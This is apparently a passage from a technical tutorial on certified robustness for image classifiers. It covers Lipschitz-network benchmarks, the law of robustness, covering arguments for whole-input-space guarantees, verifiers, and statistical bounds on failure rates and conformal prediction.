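| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
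| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

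At a similar size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Training on additional images from a generative model helps more, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 2.6 points lower, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A guarantee at that radius covers a change of about 1.9/255 in every coordinate at once, and the best network in the table certifies 55.8% of the test images at that radius.

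ImageNet, with its larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so the two clean accuracies in a table row come from different networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
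| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, from 14.2% to 22.4%. At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.5 points with more than 20 times as many parameters, though BRONet was also trained on generated images and LipNeXt was not. Sampling error alone is about ±0.4 points for each figure on the usual 50,000 test images. Both radii are also small per coordinate. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so if every coordinate changes by the same amount, a radius of 1 covers a change of only two thirds of a storage step in each.

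Hu and colleagues tested 12 configurations on 400 of the ImageNet classes to measure the effect of size. Each pair below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 1. Three configurations appear in two columns.

| Width, 32 layers | Result | Layers, width 2,048 | Result | Layers × width, 1 billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 / 22.4 | 8 × 8,192 | 49.5 / 28.6 |
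| 1,456 | 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 / 24.7 | 16 × 5,792 | 50.4 / 29.2 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 × 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 / 26.9 | 64 × 2,896 | 51.2 / 29.6 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 / 26.8 | 128 × 2,048 | 50.1 / 28.9 |

Each step in the first column doubles the parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. The evidence on depth is weaker. The configuration with 128 layers and width 2,048 has two certified accuracies, 26.8% and 28.9%, so either training runs vary by about 2 points or one of the entries is wrong. In either case, the advantage of 32 layers at a fixed size, at most 1.4 points, is too small to rely on.

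LipNeXt is the newest architecture that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial. *LiST*, from July 2026, changes the training procedure and covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

### The law of robustness

Certified networks have grown along with their accuracy, and Bubeck and Sellke offer a theoretical reason why a small Lipschitz constant might require many parameters. Their law of robustness concerns n training examples with d-dimensional inputs x_i and noisy labels y_i between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. Suppose that a function f from a class with p parameters fits the data better than the noise allows:

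(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε.

If the inputs have isoperimetry with constant c, then with high probability every such f has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ C (ε/σ) √(nd/(cp)),

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a fixed constant. Solving n equations usually takes about n parameters, so the law says that solving them with a constant L takes about d times as many.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and f must match them exactly. At least one of the two labels differs from the mean of f by 1 or more. If f has Lipschitz constant L and is chosen before the data are drawn, then by isoperimetry it equals that label at a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n examples carry that label, so the probability that f fits them all is of order exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. For N functions, the probability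 that at least one fits is at most N times as large. Functions with nearly equal parameters are nearly equal, so a class with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite class with log N of about p, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least of order nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke look at the noise in each label, z_i = y_i − E[y_i | x_i]. If f fits the labels with error below the noise level, the average of f(x_i)z_i is at least ε/4, except with small probability. A fixed smooth function is almost constant on most inputs, so it is very unlikely to follow random noise that closely.

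The bound is essentially the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all at least 1 apart, so a smooth bump of height y_i can be placed at each training point without the bumps overlapping. The resulting function has a constant L and uses n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the points onto fewer dimensions first reduces the number of parameters but increases L at the rate the law gives.

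The noise condition is necessary because a constant function fits labels that are all equal, whatever n is. It also means that the law covers only functions whose squared error is below the noise level σ². If the true label is 1 or −1 and 3% of labels are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.12. The function that returns the average label for each input, 0.94 or −0.94, has a squared error of about 0.12, so the law sets no lower limit on its L. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a very large network.

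The size of the parameters must also be at most polynomial in n and d. For a network with D layers, the general bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)), but the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layer norms is controlled, as it is in a 1-Lipschitz network. Without a limit on the weights, the law is false for three layers. Bubeck and Sellke construct a network with one adjustable parameter that selects a function from a very long list. The network's L is at most of order d^(3/2), yet for up to 2^d/100 random labels, some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of them. The construction uses a very irregular activation function, and their paper leaves open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

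For two layers, no limit on the weights is necessary, at least with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, a preprint from July, proves that a ReLU network with m hidden neurons that fits below the noise level has

L ≥ C ε √(n / ((m + 1) log(C′ m n d/ε)))

with high probability, where C and C′ are constants and the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. Such a network has about md parameters, so this matches √(nd/p) apart from the logarithm.

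The proof uses the fact that each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the function along one hyperplane, and that neurons on different hyperplanes can't cancel each other's kinks. The slope jumps at a kink by that kink's coefficient, and in a function with Lipschitz constant L it can jump by at most 2L. Huge weights can therefore remain only where they cancel on the same hyperplane, and Shmalo merges those neurons into one with a small coefficient. The argument doesn't carry over to smooth activations, which have no kinks. For n = 50,000, m = 500 and d = 3,072, the square root is about 10 without the logarithm and about 2 with it, before multiplying by the unknown constant C.

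### What remains without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Under the same conditions on noise and parameters, it proves that L is at least of order ε√(n/p), without the factor √d from the bound under isoperimetry.

The loss comes from a single step of the proof. For a function with Lipschitz constant L on a set of diameter D, Wu and colleagues replace the isoperimetric inequality by

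P(|f(X) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2D²L²)),

which doesn't contain d. With L = 1, t = 0.1 and D = 2, the right-hand side is about 2, so the inequality gives no information. The earlier example with isoperimetry gave about 4 in ten million for the same L and t.

The next table compares the two laws for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000), with every constant and logarithmic factor set to 1. Only the ratio between the columns is meaningful.

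| Parameters | With isoperimetry, √(nd/p) | Any distribution, √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 12.4 | 0.22 |
| 64 million | 1.5 | 0.028 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.018 |

A function that takes both values 1 and −1 inside a ball of radius 1 must have L of at least 1, since any two points of the ball are at most 2 apart. The bound for arbitrary distributions is therefore no stronger than this once the network has more parameters than training images, as every certified network in the tables above does.

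Wu and colleagues suggest that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and they note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. Their theorem doesn't establish that this many parameters is enough, since a weaker lower bound leaves open how many a particular distribution needs. The stronger law still applies where isoperimetry holds.

Their second result removes the condition on parameters as well. Any function that fits below the noise level, whatever its form, has L of at least order ε n^(1/d). With enough points in a ball, some points with different noise must be close together, and a function that fits both labels must be steep between them. In high dimension, the points are too far apart for this to happen. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and raising it to 2 would take about 10⁹²⁵ images. If real images effectively fill only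 10 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 2.95 for the same n.

Peter shows that the stronger rate, √(nd/p), still holds under conditions between these extremes. The law holds for inputs whose deviations have exponential instead of Gaussian tails if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For a mixture of clusters, the average of their isoperimetry constants can replace the worst one. Peter also treats networks with K outputs, where the bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of √K, about 3.2 for ten classes. This reduction disappears if the noise doesn't depend on the input.

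### How much the law explains

The law is a statement about orders of magnitude, and at the size of CIFAR-10 its proven constants are too weak to give a useful number. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for a mixture of ten components at 95% confidence requires at least 738,000/ε² training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Peter's basic version has the explicit form

L ≥ (ε/512) √(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is at least 3.9p. Even with pure noise as labels (ε = 1) and c = 1, the right-hand side exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter describes the constants as unoptimized, so this may say more about the proof than about neural networks.

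The radii in current benchmarks are also too small for the law to matter much, even if all constants are 1. The law assumes that inputs lie at a distance of about 1 from their mean. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about 0.25 × 55.4, or 14, from the average image. A radius of 36/255 is therefore about 0.01 on the law's scale. A function that equals 1 or −1 at the training images can guarantee this radius with L close to 100, and nd/L² is then about 16,000 parameters, fewer than the number of images. von Berg and colleagues also find that isoperimetry improves on a bound that ignores dimension only while L is below √(d/c), which is 55.4 here for c = 1 and so less than the L that this radius allows. The errors that certified networks still make at 36/255 therefore need another explanation, such as limited data or the restrictions that 1-Lipschitz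 layers impose.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites an analysis of random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. The analysis found that, by its measure of sensitivity, these models were not robust no matter how many parameters they had.

Bubeck and Sellke speculatively compare their law with published experiments on MNIST, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to 3 million than the 60,000 obtained by counting one parameter per training image. But the experiments measured accuracy on new images, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any pixel, while the law concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

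For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust networks need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The standard ImageNet benchmark has only about 1.3 million training images. With that number and the earlier effective dimension of 40, nd is about 50 million, and BRONet already has more parameters than that.

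## Extending certificates from tested points to the whole input space

Each certificate described so far covers one ball around one image. To cover every possible image, one could test many points and use the Lipschitz bound for the inputs between them. The number of tests grows exponentially with the input dimension, so this works for networks with a few inputs but not for images.

A guarantee for the whole input space needs a requirement that makes sense for every input. Correct classification is not such a requirement, because most lists of 3,072 numbers look like television static and have no correct class. Suppose instead that no class score may exceed 10, and let g(x) be 10 minus the highest class score for input x. An input fails if g(x) is negative, and the depth of the failure is the amount by which its highest score exceeds 10. If L is a Lipschitz bound on the scores, g changes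 by at most L times the distance between two inputs.

The inputs fill the unit cube, where each of the d coordinates runs from 0 to 1. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference keeps the arithmetic simple, because a ball of radius r is then a cube of side 2r.

### Covering the cube with certified balls

If g(x) is positive at a tested point x, every input within g(x)/L of x also passes. This is the argument behind the certified radius, with g in place of the margin. If the balls around the tested points cover the whole cube, this gives a deterministic guarantee that the network meets the requirement everywhere.

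The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius whose union contains the set. A ball of radius r has volume (2r)^d and the cube has volume 1, so covering the cube takes at least 1/(2r)^d balls. For r = 0.1 this lower bound is 5^d, and a grid with five values per coordinate (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) achieves it. Testing every grid point takes 25 tests in two dimensions, about 9.8 million in ten, and about 2 × 10²¹⁴⁷ for a CIFAR-10 image.

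Choosing the test points better can't reduce this number if one knows only L and the test results. If every test gives g = 0.1L, each certifies a radius of 0.1, and fewer than 5^d tests leave some point z more than 0.1 away from all of them. A function that equals 0.1L everywhere except in a cone-shaped dip around z can fall just below zero at z without breaking the bound L or changing any test result. The results are therefore the same for a network that always passes and one that fails at z, even if the tester chooses each point after seeing the earlier results.

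A larger g helps because it certifies a larger ball. The centre of the cube is within 0.5 of every point, so a single test there certifies the whole cube if g is at least L/2. But this requires the network's scores to stay far below the limit relative to how much they can vary.

### Finding a failure with random tests

The second argument gives a probabilistic guarantee, and only against deep failures. If the network fails at some point z with depth m, it also fails throughout the open ball of radius m/L around z, since g cannot rise from −m to zero over a shorter distance. If this ball takes up a share v of the cube, N independent tests drawn uniformly from the cube all miss it with probability (1 − v)^N. About 3/v tests bring this down to 5%. If they all pass, one can rule out a failure of depth m at 95% confidence, provided the network was fixed before the tests.

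The table gives the numbers for m/L = 0.1. The ball is then a cube of side 0.2, and its share is 0.2^d if it lies entirely inside the unit cube. If the ball is centered at a corner of the unit cube, only half of its width lies inside in each coordinate, so its share is 0.1^d.

| Input dimension | Ball's share of the cube | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for a failure at a corner | Factor if L doubles |
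|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 74 | 299 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 29 million | 30 billion | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 2 × 10⁷⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 3,072 | 6 × 10⁻²¹⁴⁸ | 5 × 10²¹⁴⁷ | 3 × 10³⁰⁷² | 6 × 10⁹²⁴ |

The corner column matters for images, because every fully black or fully saturated colour value puts the image on the boundary of the cube.

Doubling L halves the ball's radius, which multiplies the number of tests by 2^d. At d = 3,072, a bound on L that is only 1% too large multiplies the number of tests by about 19 trillion. The bounds for ordinary networks are too large by far more than 1%.

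Random tests are no better than the grid. For two inputs, the 25 grid points rule out every failure deeper than 0.1L with certainty, while 74 random tests do so only at 95% confidence and only away from the edges. At d = 3,072, a trillion random tests rule out failures deeper than 0.496L at best, while one passing test at the centre of the cube rules out every failure deeper than 0.5L.

These numbers are for the smallest failing region that L allows, and real failures may fill much more of the cube. If 1% of the cube fails, 299 random tests find a failure with 95% probability in any dimension. Random testing is therefore still a reasonable way to look for large failing regions, but in high dimension it can't rule out small ones, even with L.

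### Euclidean balls

Most published certificates use the Euclidean distance, for which a ball of radius r has volume

π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At d = 3,072 the radius must be about 13.4 for the volume to reach 1, the volume of the cube. The certified radii in the previous section ran from 0.14 to 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1 on ImageNet. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 3 × 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶, and one of radius 0.14 about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰⁸⁹. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images removes only four from these exponents.

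Even a ball of radius 13.4, which has volume 1, covers almost none of the cube when placed at its centre. A point drawn uniformly from the cube is almost always between 15.5 and 16.5 from the centre, so most of the ball lies outside the cube. Random points are at least as far from any given photograph, so uniformly drawn test points almost never fall inside a certified ball around one.

### Where these arguments work

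When the input has few dimensions, both arguments lead to usable methods. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for enclosing every output that a system can produce from a given set of inputs. The algorithm draws random inputs from that set, computes their outputs, takes the smallest convex set containing them, and extends it by a distance ε in every direction.

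The proof divides the boundary of the input set into small pieces, each at most ε/L across. If every piece contains a sample, every boundary input is within ε/L of a sample, and its output is within ε of a sampled output. The enlarged convex set therefore contains all the outputs from the boundary. The probability that some piece has no sample is at most the number of pieces times the largest chance of missing any one piece. For example, a boundary curve of length 2 splits into 100 arcs of length 0.02. The chance that 1,400 uniform samples miss at least one arc is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.00008. Lew and colleagues also get 1,400 samples for their two-input example, with L = 1, ε = 0.02 and a failure probability of at most 0.0001.

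Sampling only the boundary reduces the dimension of the set to be covered by one, but it requires that the outermost outputs come from boundary inputs. The function 1 − x² on the interval from −1 to 1 violates this condition because its largest value is at x = 0. When the condition fails, the samples have to cover the whole input set.

Lew and colleagues tested the method on a small network that controls a system with two state variables, and on a robot with three uncertain quantities (its mass and the two components of an unknown force). With 1,000 samples per calculation, the robot's controller ran ten times a second. They leave high-dimensional inputs to future work. Even in ten dimensions, dividing the faces of a cube into pieces 0.02 wide gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ pieces.

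LipVor, an algorithm that Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, introduced, carries out the covering argument and involves no probability. It certifies that a function f is positive everywhere on a bounded domain:

1. Evaluate f at some starting points. If any value is below a chosen threshold ε, report that point as a counterexample.
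2. Divide the domain into cells, one per point, so that each cell contains the inputs closer to its own point than to any other. This is a Voronoi diagram.
3. For each cell, compare the distance from its point to its farthest corner with the certified radius f/L. If the radius is larger in every cell, the balls cover the domain and f is positive everywhere.
4. Otherwise, add the farthest corner of an uncovered cell as a new point and repeat.

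The algorithm always stops. Each new point is at least ε/L from all earlier ones, so balls of radius ε/(2L) around the points don't overlap. These balls all lie in a slightly enlarged domain, so the number of points is at most the volume of that domain divided by the volume of one ball. This bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

Polo-Molina and colleagues use LipVor to prove that a network's output always rises with a certain input. A bank might need such a proof to show that a better credit history never lowers an applicant's chance of a loan. Here f is the derivative of the output with respect to that input, and L bounds how fast this derivative changes. The method needs smooth activation functions, because the derivative of a ReLU network jumps and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

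The first example is a network that predicts the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. LipVor found 36 counterexamples in 700 steps and certified only 66.2% of the domain. After retraining with a penalty at the counterexamples, it certified the whole domain in 581 steps. The second network rates job applicants on four test scores, and LipVor certified it in 423 steps with L = 0.91. With ε = 0.1, the general limit for that case is about 34,000 steps, so the method can be much faster than its worst case. It would still be impractical in 3,072 dimensions, because covering the cube takes more than 10³⁴⁶⁵ balls even if each has a radius of 1.

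### How much space an error must occupy

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, August 2026), an unreviewed single-author preprint, applies the same geometry to simulators that a planner uses to choose its next move. These programs predict how an environment responds to an action. The usual acceptance test compares the program with the real environment on random runs.

Suppose that the program and the environment both have Lipschitz constant at most L, and that their predictions differ by η at one point. The difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance. It therefore exceeds any smaller tolerance ε throughout a ball of radius (η − ε)/(2L). With n inputs, this ball has volume

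((η − ε)/L)^n,

if it lies inside the domain. Each coordinate in which the ball crosses the boundary can at most halve the volume. An error of fixed size can't be confined to a smaller region unless L is larger: confining it to volume V requires L of at least (η − ε)/V^(1/n).

This restriction is strong when the input has few dimensions. For η − ε = 1 and three dimensions, confining the error to a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ requires an L of about 2 × 10³³. With 3,072 dimensions, an L of 1.08 is enough, so the theorem still holds for images but excludes almost nothing.

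The theorem does not cover discontinuous functions, whatever the dimension. One of Aguilar Martín's test environments is a cart on a track with a wall, where the cart's velocity drops instantly to zero. The true dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant at the wall, so a program that omits the wall can be exactly right everywhere else. The theorem still covers functions that have a kink but no jump. A neural network's scores are usually continuous, so the theorem usually applies to them, but it may not apply to a complete system whose code also rounds numbers or switches between rules.

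The cart has only three inputs (position, velocity and action), few enough for the acceptance test to prove a bound. Aguilar Martín divides the region the cart can reach in its first step into K equally likely cells. After N independent samples, the chance that some cell is empty is at most K(1 − 1/K)^N. With one sample from each of 40 runs, this is 3.8% for eight cells and 8.1% for nine, so 95% confidence allows at most eight cells. Each cell is then 0.6 wide. With L = 1.27 and ε = 0.01, the program and the environment can therefore differ by at most 0.01 + 2 × 1.27 × 0.6, or about 1.53, anywhere in the region.

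The 80 steps in each run aren't independent, so the sharper calculation estimates the probability that a whole run misses a cell and raises it to the 40th power. This allows 36 cells of width 0.363 and lowers the largest possible difference between the program and the environment to 0.93. The wall causes an error of 4.2, and at this resolution no program and environment with L up to 5.77 could differ by that much inside the region.

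However, the planner rarely queries that region. Of its roughly 1.3 million queries to a program without the wall, only 1.9% had both position and velocity between −1 and 1, a box that contains the whole finely certified region. The wall's discontinuity is not the only reason the certificate misses it. The wall was at position 2 or beyond in every version of the experiment, so even a smooth error there would have been outside the certified region.

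With the wall at position 8, about 1.1% of random runs touched it, so a test of 40 runs has a 63% chance of missing it. A planner using a program that omitted the wall drove into it in all 20 episodes and earned an average return of 0.02, against 17.77 with the correct program. But a second planner, which rarely looked far enough ahead to query the program about positions beyond the wall, lost nothing on the cart.

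The minimum-volume result has a short, elementary proof. The 1.9% comes from one simulated cart and one planner, so the share may be very different in other systems. The underlying problem is more general, because a certificate covers the tested region, while an optimizer may select inputs where the model is wrong.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube, so covering that part might be enough. If they lie near a set of dimension k, the number of balls grows exponentially with k instead of d. With radius 0.1, covering a ten-dimensional cube takes 9.8 million balls. For dimension 40, which Bubeck and Sellke cite as an estimate for ImageNet, it takes about 9 × 10²⁷, which is far fewer than 10²¹⁴⁷ but still too many to test.

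Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, develop this idea to bound the gap between a network's average error on a sample of n inputs and its average error on the whole distribution. The main term is a Lipschitz constant multiplied by about n^(−1/k), where k is the intrinsic dimension of the data as represented by some layer of the network. For n = 50,000, n^(−1/k) is 0.34 at k = 10 and 0.76 at k = 40. Reducing it to 0.1 at k = 40 would take 10⁴⁰ samples. If the network is chosen independently of the sample, this approach isn't needed for an average such as a failure rate, which can be bounded without reference to dimension.

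The low dimension is also an assumption about the input distribution. The definition Yu and colleagues use lets the covering leave out a small share of the probability, which shrinks as the balls get smaller. That is reasonable for an average, but a worst-case guarantee must cover every input, however rare.

A low-dimensional set of photographs also does not limit what the network does elsewhere. Suppose that one colour value is zero in every photograph from a certain camera, and that the network multiplies this value by 1,000 and adds the result to the score for "ship". This has no effect on photographs from that camera, but raising the value by one storage step (1/255) adds 3.9 to the score. A Lipschitz bound that holds only along the set of photographs would not cover this change. A bound for the whole cube would have to be at least 1,000, which would make every certified ball tiny.

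If the Lipschitz bound holds on the whole cube, certified balls that cover the photographs also protect a thin layer around them. When every photograph is within a distance s of a tested image whose certified radius is at least r, every input within r − s of a photograph lies in a certified ball. For r = 0.14, every photograph that could occur would have to be within 0.14 of a tested image, whereas two typical CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart.

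### Verifiers that split the problem

The argument that no choice of test points can beat the covering number assumes that only L and the test results are known. This limit doesn't apply to branch-and-bound verifiers, because they also use the network's weights. They compute a lower bound on the margin over a whole region of inputs. The proof is complete if the bound is positive; otherwise, they split the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and compute a new bound for each.

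A construction from Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, shows how this can work. Two ReLUs receive the same number s, one with 0.5 added and the other with 0.5 subtracted, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The result is never negative, because the first ReLU always receives the larger number. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that treats the two ReLUs separately finds that the first is at least 0 and the second at most 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. One split is enough to improve this:

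- If the second ReLU is off, its output is 0 and the difference is at least 0.
- If it is on, s is at least 0.5, so the first output is at least 1 and the difference at least 0.5.

The proof has two cases whether s is computed from two inputs or from 3,072. Troxell and colleagues combine many such pairs and add a positive constant to the score of the correct class. The resulting network provably predicts the same class for every possible input. A guarantee for the whole input space can therefore exist in high dimension if the network has a suitable structure.

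The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cases. Each split can double that number, so with u ReLUs that may be on or off there are up to 2^u cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for u = 300. Better bounds settle many cases early, and Troxell and colleagues note that current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters. But this applies to small regions around single inputs, where many ReLUs can't switch, whereas nearly all of them can switch over the whole cube of images.

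Verification software can also be wrong. Troxell and colleagues built test problems whose answers they had proved, ran five leading verifiers on them, and found several issues with numerical tolerances and one programming bug. Such errors can go unnoticed on ordinary benchmarks, which don't include the correct answers. In the annual competition for these tools, a majority vote settles disagreements caused by numerical tolerances, and a network counts as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample. Before relying on a verifier's proof, users should run the same version on problems with known answers.

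## Bounding the failure rate from a random sample

To bound a network's failure rate, a tester needs neither its Lipschitz constant nor its input dimension. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the network and write down what counts as a failure on a single input.
2. Choose a number of tests, N, and a confidence level, 1 − δ. Draw N new inputs independently from the distribution that the guarantee should cover.
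3. Run the network on these inputs and count the failures, k.
4. Compute the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. This rate is the upper bound.

The definition of failure chosen in the first step can greatly change the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions for language models. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers that fail to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish. A bound under the narrowest definition doesn't limit the rate of the other kinds of failure. For the image classifier, a failure is again a prediction of the wrong class.

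### When no test fails

A network with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability is below δ. After N tests without a failure, one can therefore state at confidence level 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

The bound contains neither d nor L. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is 3/N.

For example, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0003. This still allows an average of 300 failures in a million uses. A forecast for deployment should use this upper bound, because the observed failure rate of zero would predict no failures. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many tests.

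A zero-failure test often rejects networks that meet the limit. If the limit is 0.001 and the true failure rate is half that, the network has only a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A plan with 17,000 tests that allows up to 10 failures supports the same limit with about the same confidence, and the same network has a 76% chance of passing it. The tester has to choose between the plans in advance, because starting with the short test and switching to the long one after a failure would give a bad network two chances to pass.

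### The exact bound and Hoeffding's bound

If k of the N tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of N. Statisticians call the solution the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is false only if the count is so low that a count this low or lower has a probability below δ at the true failure rate. The chance of drawing such a sample is itself below δ.

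Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call this the holdout method and give a form that most statistical software can compute directly. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. (The Beta distributions are a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1.)

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

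p ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The table compares the two for 10,000 tests at 95% confidence.

| Failures | Observed rate | Exact bound | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 1.23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.170% | 1.32% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.18% | 2.22% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50.8% | 51.2% |

Hoeffding's bound adds the same 1.22 points however many failures are observed, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a failure rate of one half. This makes it far too loose for rare failures. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million would take 1.5 trillion tests without a failure, instead of 3 million. The bound is more useful for the average of a quantity that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as a loss, where the binomial formula doesn't apply.

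### Split conformal prediction

The binomial bound measures how often a given network fails. Conformal prediction instead fixes an acceptable error rate α and enlarges the network's answers until they meet it. The answer becomes a set of classes, and an error means that the true class is missing from the set. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades. The split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002 to save computation, works as follows:

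1. Train the network and fix it. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when class y fits image x badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y.
2. Choose α, and draw n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration images. Compute the score of each one with its true class.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up to a whole number.
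4. For a new image, output every class whose score is at most the threshold.

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 900.9, which rounds up to k = 901, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If k is larger than n, no finite threshold is enough and the set must contain all ten classes. A finite threshold at an error rate of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 calibration images.

The proof uses only ranks. Add the new image's score, computed with its true class, to the n calibration scores. If the images are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. For example, with nine calibration images and α = 0.2, the threshold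 is the eighth smallest score, and the new score falls in the lowest eight of ten places 80% of the time. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, the probability exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes.

An inaccurate network still achieves the guaranteed coverage rate, but with larger prediction sets. The rate is an average over new images, so it can be much lower for some kinds of image than for others.

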